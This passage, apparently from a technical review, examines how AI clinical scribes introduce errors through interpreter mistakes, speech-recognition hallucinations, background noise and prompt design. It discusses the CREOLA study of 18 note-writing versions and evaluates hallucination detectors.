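Only the substitutions and additions introduced false information into the interpreted conversation. Each scribe carried 5 of those 11 errors into its notes, a survival rate (s) of about 0.45 in the earlier two-stage formula.

### From utterance to note

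In one scene, a caregiver says in Spanish that a child has no fever but coughs at night and wheezes when breathing. The interpreter says only, "No fever, but he coughs at night." Vendor B's note mentions the cough but not the wheeze. Vendor A's note has "a persistent cough and nighttime wheezing". The software probably picked up the wheeze from the Spanish, but it attached "at night" to the wrong symptom.

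In another scene, the clinician recommends two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter tells the patient every four. Both notes record six hours, so the investigators counted the error as not propagated. The notes are correct about the clinician's advice, but a colleague who read them later would find no sign that the patient heard a different interval. With 500 mg tablets, the interpreter's version comes to 6,000 mg a day, well above the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg.

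A third error produced a false denial in both notes. The clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about bright red blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied black stools, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding. The scribes seem to have combined the clinician's full English question with the patient's answer to the interpreter's shorter one.

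Vendor A also wrote that a patient had "no other hearing problems" after the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well. Rabotin and colleagues counted these unsupported denials as propagated errors, though they could also count as hallucinations by the scribe. Without them, the totals fall to 9 of 20 for vendor A and 11 of 20 for vendor B.

### Why a scribe recovers from one error and not another

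The recording contains both the original words and the interpreter's version, so a scribe that can use both has the correct information. The simplest explanation for the results is that both scribes relied mainly on the English, which is the original for clinician speech but the interpreter's version for patient speech. A scribe that ignored the Spanish would avoid most errors in clinician speech and repeat every error in patient speech, which is close to what vendor B did.

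Vendor A avoided two interpreter errors in patient speech. In both, the interpreter had left out a detail, the wheeze in one case and a yellow crust on a rash in the other. A scribe can add an omitted detail from the Spanish without contradicting the English. But when the interpreter changed an itching throat to a burning one, the two versions conflicted, and both scribes wrote "burning".

Rabotin and colleagues suggest that the software may also give more weight to clinicians than to interpreters, and more to interpreters than to patients. Their scenes cannot separate this from the effect of language, because every clinician spoke English and every patient spoke Spanish. A scene with a Spanish-speaking clinician and an English-speaking patient would help distinguish the two effects.

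The low rate for additions probably has a similar explanation. Vendor B repeated every error in patient speech, so the three additions it did not repeat must all have been in clinician speech.

### What twenty errors can show

The study shows that two commercial scribes can carry interpreter errors into a note, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often. If the 20 errors were a random sample, 11 of 20 would be compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%. The difference of one error between the vendors is too small to show that either performs better.

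The difference between patient and clinician speech is more convincing, at least for vendor B. Rabotin and colleagues report only counts. Applying Fisher's exact test to those counts gives a probability of about 0.0007 for a gap as large as vendor B's if the speaker made no difference, and about 0.07 for vendor A's. Both calculations treat the errors as independent, although the errors come from only five conversations.

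The rates also don't measure how many real interpreted visits lead to a false note, because that depends on how often interpreters make such mistakes. And the interpreter may not have caused all of the "propagated" omissions. When the interpreter left out a warning not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days, vendor A's note left it out too, even though the clinician had said it in English. Vendor A might have omitted the warning even with a perfect interpreter, which could be checked with a correctly interpreted recording of the same scene.

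### Misheard drugs, lost answers and wrong speakers

Speech recognition can introduce errors in any visit. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of its use in clinical documentation, lists mistakes in drug names, measurements, negation and left-right distinctions among the persistent, clinically important errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe. Several had to correct the names of less common medicines, including chemotherapy drugs. Speech recognition is more likely to output a common word than a rare name that sounds similar.

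Speech recognition often misses short answers, and the review gives a failure rate of more than 94% for brief "yes/no" cues. If a clinician asks about allergies and the software misses the patient's "mm-hm", the transcript contains a question with no answer, and the note-writing model has to leave the item blank or guess. Reviewers of three commercial scribes, discussed in a later section, found that the scribes could invent a name or allergy when speech was inaudible.

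Wrong speaker labels can cause errors even when every word is transcribed correctly. According to *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), the reverse of Kuhn's "Chest pain?" example also happens: crediting a patient's symptom to the clinician can turn a complaint into a clinician's finding. Guo and colleagues heard about one draft that attributed a spouse's transplant status to the patient, and another that included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders after a nurse came into the room to talk about them.

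A later stage can remove some of these errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues played interrupted consultations to six scribes. Words from the interruption appeared in five of the transcripts but only one of the notes. When there were three or more speakers, two scribes often failed to tell them apart, and their notes attributed the third person's statements to the patient. An unrelated interruption is easier to filter out than a relative's symptom, which sounds just like a patient's.

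### Text written during silence

Some speech recognition software adds whole sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured this in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They used 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed each recording twice in spring 2023, looked for passages that differed between the two transcripts and were longer than the true text, and checked these by hand.

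Whisper invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses text that Whisper invented identically in both runs. About 38% of the transcriptions with invented text contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or a false health condition. One recording ended with "Cinderella danced with the prince and…", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

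Silence seems to be part of the cause. Recordings with a larger share of non-speech were more likely to produce invented text, and the rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia, who pause more, against 1.2% for the comparison group. Consultations also contain long pauses, such as when a clinician types or examines the patient.

By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Most of the 187 had triggered inventions in both spring runs, so luck alone cannot explain the drop, and Koenecke and colleagues credit updates to Whisper. They found no comparable inventions in five other companies' products and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they report that comparison only for recordings on which Whisper had already failed, so it could not reveal cases where another recogniser fails and Whisper does not.

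*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three other recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3, a later version, did so for 40.3% of the speech-free clips in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). These rates are far higher than 1.4% because the audio contained no speech, so they do not predict how often a consultation transcript will contain invented text.

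Developers can reduce some of these hallucinations inside the speech recogniser. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted Whisper's internal signals and cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% on their own set of speech-free sounds. The 2025 investigation produced a list of Whisper's most common hallucinations so that software could delete them. Such a list can catch "Thank you for watching", which a note-writing model would probably ignore anyway, but it is much less likely to catch an invented sentence about a drug.

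### Following recognition errors into the note

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of noise through a complete pipeline. They added either room noise (from an office, a cafeteria or traffic) or other people's speech to recordings of 272 acted consultations. Whisper large-v3 transcribed every version, and one language model with fixed settings turned each transcript into a structured note. Differences between the notes for the same consultation should therefore come from the noise.

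GPT-5.2 scored each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. A note counted as unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, meaning it had at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at risk. The researchers also counted notes with a new false "safety flag", or critical warning. A flag was false if it was not in the checked facts, and new if the note from the clean recording did not contain the same false flag.

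| Sound | Unsafe notes | Notes with a new false safety flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean recording | 13.6% | (baseline) |
| Mild room noise | 27.2% | 44.1% |
| Loud room noise | 40.4% | 66.2% |
| Mild background speech | 66.9% | 75.4% |
| Loud background speech | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The consultation audio was about 30 times as powerful as the noise in the mild condition and about three times as powerful in the loud one. With mild room noise, the word error rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of unsafe notes doubled. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

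Published examples show how an error of a few words can change what a patient appears to have reported. One patient says, "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the transcript loses "don't". Another can walk up three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, but the transcript has "three or four steps". In a third, two hours of intense pain become two days. In a fourth, a patient describes an aching ankle, and the noisy transcript adds a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin".

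The background speech ran through the whole consultation, which is harsher than the noise in most clinics. "Unsafe" also covers omissions as well as false findings. Other tests found less alarming effects. All six scribes that Ha and colleagues tested coped well with typing and office sounds, though the test used only four consultations. In BMJ Future Health's *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (2025), noise mainly increased omissions.

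The evidence on accents is also mixed. Some of the clinicians in Irvine blamed accents for wrong terms. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* reports that Draper and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of accent on total errors in simulated visits, but that recognition was much worse for a speech impairment that affects the pattern of sounds.

### Checking against a faulty transcript

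A checker that compares the note with the transcript cannot detect an error that is already in the transcript. Suppose a draft contains six false findings, four copied from the transcript and two added by the note-writing model. A perfect checker would remove the two that the model added and pass the other four as supported. An LLM judge using the same transcript would then give the note a hallucination rate of zero.

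Jiang and colleagues tested such a checker at the loudest noise level. The note-writing model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each safety-relevant item. A second model call removed unsupported content. A simple program discarded any quotation that did not match the transcript exactly and blanked important fields that had no valid quotation left.

| Loud noise | Unsafe notes without checker | Unsafe notes with checker |
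| --- | --- | --- |
| Room noise | 40.4% | 33.5% |
| Background speech | 91.5% | 71.0% |

The checker helped somewhat, probably because a garbled transcript also leads the model to write things that are not in it. It could not catch "I take Metformin", because the transcript contains those exact words. The remaining unsafe notes don't all come from inherited errors, since the checker's deletions can also cause omissions.

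Human reviewers have the same difficulty if they read only the transcript. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of "upper right canine" transcribed as "upper left canine", which is plausible on the page. Listening to the recording would expose the mistake. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a doctor graded the summaries while listening to the consultations, and Abridge's users can play the audio behind a line of the note. To catch an interpreter's error, the listener also has to understand both languages. Reviewers can't check the audio once the organisation has deleted the recording.

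### Giving the scribe video as well as sound

Another approach is to give the scribe better input. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tried this with medication histories, in which a pharmacist asks what a patient takes and often looks at the boxes. Ten pharmacists acted out the interviews in pairs, and the one playing the clinician wore camera glasses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a form directly from each recording. A second prompt had the model check its draft against the original video, so this check did not depend on a transcript.

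The researchers tuned the prompts on 10 recordings and tested the scribe on 100 others, first with video and then with the sound alone.

| 2,160 data points | Video and sound | Sound only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong content | 36 | 52 |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| All errors | 46 | 410 |
| Drug name correct | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |

Most of the improvement came from information printed on a box, which people may not read aloud. Strength and form accounted for 267 of the 410 errors with sound only. The drop in wrong content, from 52 to 36, could be due to chance (P = 0.063), so the trial is much stronger evidence that video reduces omissions than that it reduces hallucinated findings.

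Wrong content made up 36 of the 46 errors that remained with video. The scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin, and a 145 mg product as 160 mg. It also gave pain as the reason for a medicine when nobody had mentioned a reason. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth.

The conditions favoured video. The rooms were quiet and well lit, the labels were new, every interview included medicine packages, and the team had tuned the prompts on video but not on audio alone. Video can confirm a drug name that is garbled in the audio, but not whether a patient said "burning" or "itching".

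## Eighteen versions of one note-writing system compared (CREOLA, 2025)

Most of the pipeline comparisons so far relied on similarity scores or expert preferences. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check every sentence of the notes from 18 versions of one system. The version that listed facts before writing the note produced six times as many hallucinated sentences as a version that wrote the note directly.

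All the researchers worked for TORTUS, a London company that makes an AI scribe, and the first two versions were prompts from that product. The researchers named their review platform CREOLA, short for Clinical Review of LLMs and AI.

### What the doctors checked

The standard test used 25 mock consultations from PriMock57. According to Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, these were remote visits in which actors called from mobile phones, each with a card describing a common complaint such as a urinary tract infection or migraine. A clinician can examine very little on a call, so there were few physical findings to record. The visits averaged only about nine minutes and were probably easier to summarise than a long visit about several illnesses.

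The model was a 2023 release of GPT-4, set to vary its wording as little as possible. The researchers paid 50 doctors £5 per note to review the output. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and marked it as hallucinated if the transcript did not support it. They also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements, but Asgari and colleagues do not report how common these were.

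The reviewers rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They also sorted the hallucinations into four types. The examples come from the paper's *Supplementary materials*.

| Type | Sentences | Example | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | 82 | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody mentioned | Major |
| Negation | 56 | "No other significant symptoms", although the patient reported tiredness and feeling hot | Major |
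| Contextual | 33 | Cough and breathlessness that both began two weeks ago, although the cough had lasted more than three | Minor |
| Causality | 20 | Chest pain that is "possibly stress related", a link the doctor did not make | Major |

Fabrications are outright inventions, negations and contextual errors are mostly distortions, and causality errors are closer to inferred findings. These types overlap, and the supplement lists one sentence, about a chronic cough "possibly exacerbated by smoking", as an example of both fabrication and causality. A reviewer commented that the assessment was accurate but that nobody had stated it. The doctors were fairly strict in counting such sentences as errors, and a more lenient standard would have given lower rates.

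Classifying errors as major or minor also involves judgement. The reviewers rated the wrong cough duration as minor, but the NHS advises people to see a GP about a cough that lasts more than three weeks.

### What the average rates leave out

Across all 18 versions, 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The reviewers rated 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (17%) as major.

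The hallucination rate is per note sentence and the omission rate is per transcript sentence, which makes omissions look less common than they were. A transcript has about 110 sentences, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain, while a note has about 29. The average note contained 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions, a ninefold difference. A single hallucination is more likely to lead to harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

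Major hallucinations were most common in the Plan section, where a colleague looks for instructions. The paper reports shares of 21% for the Plan, 10.5% for the Assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These appear to be shares of all 191 hallucinated sentences, because they match 40, 20 and 10 sentences almost exactly. If so, nearly half of the 84 major hallucinations were in the Plan.

The 1.47% is also an average over very different systems. Version 5, the one that listed facts first, produced under 6% of the notes but 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences (28%). Without it, the rate would be about 1.1%, assuming its notes were of average length. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote and 25 based on ACI-Bench visits, although elsewhere the paper describes all 450 as model-written notes on PriMock57.

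### From sentences to notes

A clinician signs whole notes, so the share of notes with at least one hallucination is more useful than the share of sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, a note of 25 sentences has this chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^25 = 1 − 0.9853^25 ≈ 0.31

About 31% of 25-sentence notes would contain a hallucination, rising to 35% at this study's average length of 29 sentences. Major hallucinations occur in 0.65% of sentences, so 15% of 25-sentence notes would contain at least one.

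In practice, the errors are not independent. If a model misreads who had an operation, the mistake can appear in the history and again in the assessment. Some consultations are harder to summarise than others, and every version that used the same 25 consultations received the same confusing passages. Error rates also varied by version, with version 5 producing 2.2 hallucinated sentences per note and the others averaging 0.3.

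The 31% is probably too high, because the same number of errors affects fewer notes when the errors cluster. The 191 hallucinated sentences could have affected at most 191 of the 450 notes (42%), with one in each. If the affected notes had an average of two each, the share would be 21%, and with three each it would be 14%. When errors cluster, a clinician finds more notes without hallucinations, but a note with one hallucination is more likely than usual to contain another.

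### Changing the prompt

Asgari and colleagues intended to change one thing at a time and compare each new version with a baseline. They call the versions experiments and describe 16 of the 18. The table gives the counts for five of these 16, each covering 25 notes.

| Version | Method | Hallucinations (major) | Omissions (major) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Structured prompt | 9 (4) | 138 (24) |
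| 8 | Structured prompt with new template and style rules | 8 (1) | 84 (10) |
| 5 | List of facts, then note | 54 (25) | 235 (47) |
| 6 | Output in fixed fields for each problem | 4 (split not given) | 191 (61) |
| 11 | Same, with style rules and clearer field descriptions | 3 (2) | 54 (0) |

**Version 3 to version 8.** Both prompts told the model, in capitals, not to add anything the transcript did not mention. Version 3 still produced nine hallucinations, so the instruction was not enough by itself. Version 8's prompt used a SOAP template that explained what belonged in each field, and it allowed the model to leave out empty sections or mark a problem's status as "unknown". It also asked for every important negative finding the clinician had elicited.

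Omissions fell by 39%. The journal article presents the drop in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 as a 75% reduction. Asgari and colleagues' 2024 preprint adds that minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 7, so the total fell only from 9 to 8. If both prompts were equally likely to cause major hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen more than a third of the time. The drop in major omissions, from 24 to 10, is less likely to be chance, because a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time if both prompts were equally likely to cause them and the errors were independent.

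Too many instructions changed at once to tell which ones helped, and some may have done harm. Version 3's prompt prohibited the model from linking causes to conditions unless the physician had done so. Version 8's prompt dropped this rule. It also required the model to always record whether drug allergies were "present or not". If nobody asked about allergies, the easiest way to follow that instruction is to write that there are none, even though the prompt's general ban on additions forbids it.

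Compared with version 1, the original product prompt, version 8 similarly had fewer major and minor omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. A prompt that asks for more detail may lead the model to include more false information as well as more true information.

**Version 6 to version 11.** These versions had to produce output for an electronic record, so the model filled in fixed fields for each of the patient's problems. Version 6 had four hallucinations but 191 omissions, 61 of them major. It would rank above versions 3 and 8 on hallucinations alone, although its notes left out far more than version 8's.

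The next three versions kept the format and changed the instructions. Version 9 added the style rules, version 10 described the examination and comments fields more clearly, and version 11 limited the output to four headings. By version 11, the major omissions had disappeared and the minor ones had fallen from 130 to 54, without an increase in hallucinations, which went from four to three. The changes clarified the instructions for a single task and did not add a stage.

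Other changes to the prompt included an extra sentence about recording medication (version 4) and a switch to the physician's first-person perspective (version 7).

**Version 16** used a new method for producing customised notes from a template, with the team's SOAP note as the template. It produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than version 8. The description of the method is too brief to explain why.

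### Listing the facts first

Version 5 split the work into two steps. GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short individual facts, a process the researchers call atomisation, and then wrote the note from those facts. The aim was to organise the clinical details more precisely.

| 25 notes | Version 3, direct | Version 5, facts first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 |
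| Major omissions | 24 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 |

Every kind of error increased, with hallucinations rising sixfold and omissions by 70%. The team abandoned the method without doing the full safety assessment. This increase is far too large to plausibly be chance, though the drop from four major hallucinations to one could be. Version 5 also did worse than version 1.

The extra omissions make sense because the writer had no transcript from which to restore facts the extractor left out, and it may have dropped others itself.

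The extra hallucinations could have come from either step. Extraction can create errors because short facts lose the context that shows whom they are about, when they happened and how certain they are. For example, if a patient says, "Mum had a clot after her operation," an extractor might reduce this to "blood clot" and "operation". Each fact looks correct by itself, but the writer could then put both in the patient's own history. Even if the extracted list is accurate, the writer may add a plausible link between the facts, such as a cause that connects two symptoms.

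Asgari and colleagues counted errors only in the finished notes. Giving the second step a list of facts that doctors had corrected (an oracle input) would have shown how many of the hallucinations came from that step.

Version 5 also had a different system prompt and instructions in the third person, which may have contributed to the sixfold increase in hallucinations. These changes are unlikely to account for most of it, because changes in wording made a much smaller difference in the other versions.

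Extraction made little difference to the scores in MEDSUM-ENT, where the writing step also received the dialogue. Chen's two-stage system wrote without the dialogue and scored worse than the one-stage model. Extraction therefore appears to be most harmful when it replaces the transcript. Version 5 would have tested this directly if it had given the writing step both the facts and the transcript. Newer models probably extract facts more accurately than the GPT-4 of 2023, so the size of the increase may be different for them.

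### Adding a revision step

Two versions added a stage after the note instead of before it. In each, a second call to the model reviewed and revised the draft.

Version 14 had slightly fewer major omissions and minor hallucinations than version 8. The paper describes version 14 as building on version 11, which used a different output format. The prompt changed along with the added step, so the small improvement might have come from the prompt.

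Version 15 applied the check to "Bad SOAP" notes, which contained many hallucinations and omissions. The revised notes had fewer major hallucinations and omissions than those from version 3. That is encouraging, but the best comparison would be with the same bad notes before revision, and the paper does not say whether version 3 produced them.

The revision step did not cause the kind of damage that fact extraction did. A reviser starts with a complete draft, so if it changes nothing, the note is no worse. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* describes a later system that locates unsupported passages, edits them and checks the edits.

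### Are the notes better than human ones?

Asgari and colleagues write that careful engineering can achieve "sub-human clinical error rates". Their human figures come from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), in which five GPs listened to all 57 PriMock57 consultations and corrected five notes for each. BART-based models wrote four of the notes and the consulting clinician wrote the fifth, but the GPs did not know that one was human.

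The CREOLA paper compares the major errors of versions 8 and 11 with all the errors in the human notes. The table also includes the versions' minor errors.

| Errors per note | Incorrect or hallucinated statements | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human notes, all errors | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| BART notes, all errors | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Version 8, major errors only | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Version 8, all errors | 0.32 | 3.4 |
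| Version 11, major errors only | 0.08 | 0 |
| Version 11, all errors | 0.12 | 2.2 |

With all errors included, both versions still have lower figures than the human notes, but version 8's advantage on omissions shrinks from nearly tenfold to about 14%.

The two studies also counted errors differently. Moramarco and colleagues assessed only the Subjective part of the note, which should have produced lower counts than a review of the whole note. But their GPs took their own notes from the audio and then rewrote each draft until they were satisfied, which is likely to turn up more faults than checking sentences against a transcript. Some GPs recorded far more detail than others, so part of the omission count reflects differences in style. The GPs' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.37 for the number of omissions and 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements, where 1 is perfect agreement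 and 0.67 is the usual minimum.

Some of the human "errors" were also questionable. Moramarco and colleagues asked a lead clinician to re-examine two of the human notes. In one, the clinician agreed that two statements were wrong. The doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were all vomiting, when only one child had been, and had called the patient's vomit "bilious", a word the patient never used. The clinician found nothing wrong in the other note, where the GPs had marked as errors conditions that the doctor had inferred but the patient had not stated.

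TORTUS had better evidence for comparing the model with clinicians. For version 17, members of its clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts, and reviewers assessed them in the same way as the model's notes. According to the *Supplementary materials*, the clinicians' notes had fewer omissions than version 8's but slightly more major hallucinations, of which version 8 had one. A difference of a few errors in 25 notes is weak evidence that GPT-4 hallucinated less than the clinicians. The omissions result contradicts the claim that the model's error rates were lower than humans', at least for version 8.

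This test may still have favoured the model. Clinicians normally write about a patient they have just seen, and they may make different mistakes when they work from a transcript of someone else's consultation.

Versions 8 and 11 were also the best of the 18, and the team had refined the prompts on the same 25 consultations that it used to measure error rates. Choosing the best versions this way tends to favor ones that were partly lucky, so their error rates would probably be higher on new visits. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes. The paper says that version 18 used ACI-Bench, but does not discuss whether the error rates stayed low on that data.

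In a summary for buyers, TORTUS describes the test set as "450 simulated NHS consultations", but most of the 450 notes came from the same 25 consultations. In the same summary, TORTUS says CREOLA now runs automatically on every note. The published error rates come from doctors reading each sentence, so they do not measure how many hallucinations an automatic check would find.

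## Adding a stage that detects and corrects unsupported statements

CREOLA's revision steps had a model reread a whole draft and improve it. Newer systems check the draft one claim at a time, so they can fix a false statement without changing the rest of the note. In the earlier two-stage formula, such a stage should lower s, the chance that a false finding survives, while keeping k, the chance that a true one survives, close to 1.

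### Checking a note claim by claim

Most of these systems work in four steps:

1. **Split.** Software breaks the draft into claims that can each be true or false. "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension" becomes three claims, about age, sex and blood pressure.
2. **Find evidence.** For each claim, the software looks for passages of the transcript on the same subject.
3. **Judge.** A model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
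4. **Act.** The system deletes the claim, rewrites it or flags it for the clinician.

Each step can go wrong. In an example from TORTUS, a patient takes paracetamol "when needed" for headaches, but the note says 500 mg twice daily. A judge that checks the whole sentence as one claim may accept it, because the patient does take paracetamol. If the software checks the drug, dose and frequency separately, it should reject the dose and frequency. Rewriting the sentence can then restore "when needed", while deleting it would remove a medicine the patient does take from the note.

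Finding the right evidence can also be difficult. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* gives the example of a patient who reports taking Prozac for about two years and then says it was actually Lexapro. A search that returns only the first remark would support the wrong drug. Searching the transcript also cannot expose errors in the transcript itself.

Some systems look for evidence outside the transcript. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks facts in model-written clinical text against the patient's electronic health record. The record can confirm that a patient prescribed metformin has diabetes, even if nobody mentions the diabetes during the visit. But an old entry might also seem to support a symptom that the patient no longer has. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* describes a test that first compares the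 facts in a draft with a clinician's note, then checks any that are missing from the note against the transcript. True details that the clinician left out therefore don't count as errors, although they did in the concept-precision scores of the early pipelines.

### Why word overlap misses a reversed finding

ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the reference note says "The patient denies chest pain."

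| Generated sentence | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient reports chest pain. | 4 | 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80 |
| No chest pain. | 2 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.50 |

The false sentence scores higher than the true one, because ROUGE gives "denies" no more weight than "the".

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, give the example of "Back pain stopped 8 days ago" and "Low back pain started 8 years ago". ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, gives these two sentences an F1 score of 0.62. The researchers compared 21 automatic metrics with expert annotations of hallucinations. A useful metric should have a correlation with the hallucination rate close to −1, since better scores should go with fewer hallucinations. For ROUGE-1, the correlation was −0.08 on 400 summaries of short dialogue excerpts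 and −0.55 on 54 longer notes. The result for longer notes may overstate ROUGE's usefulness, because their reference notes began as drafts from summarisation models, which makes shared wording more likely. The study did not test reversed negations separately.

Scores of this kind also depend on the quality of the reference notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 reference notes from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench against their transcripts in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. In PriMock57, more than half of the discrepancies of any severity were missing facts, some of which a concise note might reasonably leave out. A live consultation has no reference note, so a correction stage needs a detector that works without one.

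### Detectors that compare the note with the conversation

In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025), BN, Shing and colleagues at Amazon tested hallucination detectors on two datasets built from ACI-Bench.

The team created the hallucinations in the first dataset, Leave-N-Out, by changing the conversations instead of the notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked N facts from a note and rewrote the transcript without them, leaving N unsupported facts in the note. Medical scribes checked the 570 altered transcripts and had to correct only 428 lines in total. The second dataset contains natural hallucinations in notes written by four language models. Scribes labelled each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of error. The team counted the first three as errors, so an inferred finding such as "type 2 diabetes" could count as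 one.

The table shows how strongly each detector's output correlated with the number of errors, ignoring the sign.

| Detector | Planted errors | Natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| FENICE, a claim-checking metric from outside medicine | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| One prompt asking for the number of errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| One prompt asking for a list of errors | 0.13 | 0.23 |
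| Facts in the note checked by a model against the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Facts in the note checked by a model against facts extracted from the transcript | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Same two lists of facts, matched by similarity of meaning (BioBERT) | 0.42 | 0.37 |

FENICE did best on planted errors but was almost useless on natural ones, so a good result on planted errors is a poor guide to performance on real drafts. Even the metric with the highest correlation on natural errors, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in error counts.

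The researchers had expected the full transcript to work better than a list of extracted facts, because extraction can remove context. They suggest that a list is easier to search. In CREOLA, replacing the transcript with a list greatly increased errors, but there the model had to write from the list, not just check against it.

Another limitation of correlation is that it would stay the same if a detector wrongly flagged ten extra facts in every note. A detector can therefore rank notes well by their number of errors and still be unsafe for deciding which sentences to delete.

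### Using the model's own attention

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, present ClinTrace, a hallucination detector that uses a language model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier word counts towards the next. For each word of the summary, ClinTrace averages the weights across all parts of the model, adds them up within each sentence of the source, and keeps the largest total. It then combines these word scores into one score per summary sentence. A low score means that no single source sentence received much attention weight while the model was writing the summary sentence, so that sentence may be invented.

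The method needs no second model, but it worked better for one of the two models tested than for the other. The team measured detection with AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random unsupported passage as more suspicious than a random supported one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model that wrote the summaries | ClinTrace | Similarity to the closest source passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
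| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, trained on medical data | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, general-purpose | 0.59 | 0.70 |

A simple similarity score was about as good for the medical model and clearly better for the general one. An LLM judge supplied the labels for this test, and the researchers checked 100 passages by hand.

For the medical model, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of passages raised the share of remaining passages that were fully supported from 61.7% to 72.6%. Since there were 3,000 passages in total, about 490 of the 600 withheld were not fully supported, and about 660 such passages remained in the summaries.

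Attention is probably a poor way to detect distortions, because a model that turns "no burning" into "reports burning" may have attended to exactly the right line of the conversation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that strong attention to a passage does not prove that the passage supports the sentence.

### How rare errors make most flags wrong

About 82% of the passages that ClinTrace withheld were correctly withheld, but 38% of all the passages were not fully supported. When errors are rarer, a larger share of flags falls on true statements, and in CREOLA, doctors found hallucinations in only about 1.5% of sentences.

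A hypothetical detector has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of unsupported sentences, and 95% specificity, so it passes 95% of supported ones. If 15 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, it flags on average 0.90 × 15 = 13.5 unsupported sentences and 0.05 × 985 ≈ 49 supported ones. Only 13.5 of about 63 flags, or 22%, are correct.

| Bad sentences per 1,000 | Bad sentences flagged | Good sentences flagged | Share of flags that are right |
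| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 13.5 | 49 | 22% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 380 | 342 | 31 | 92% |

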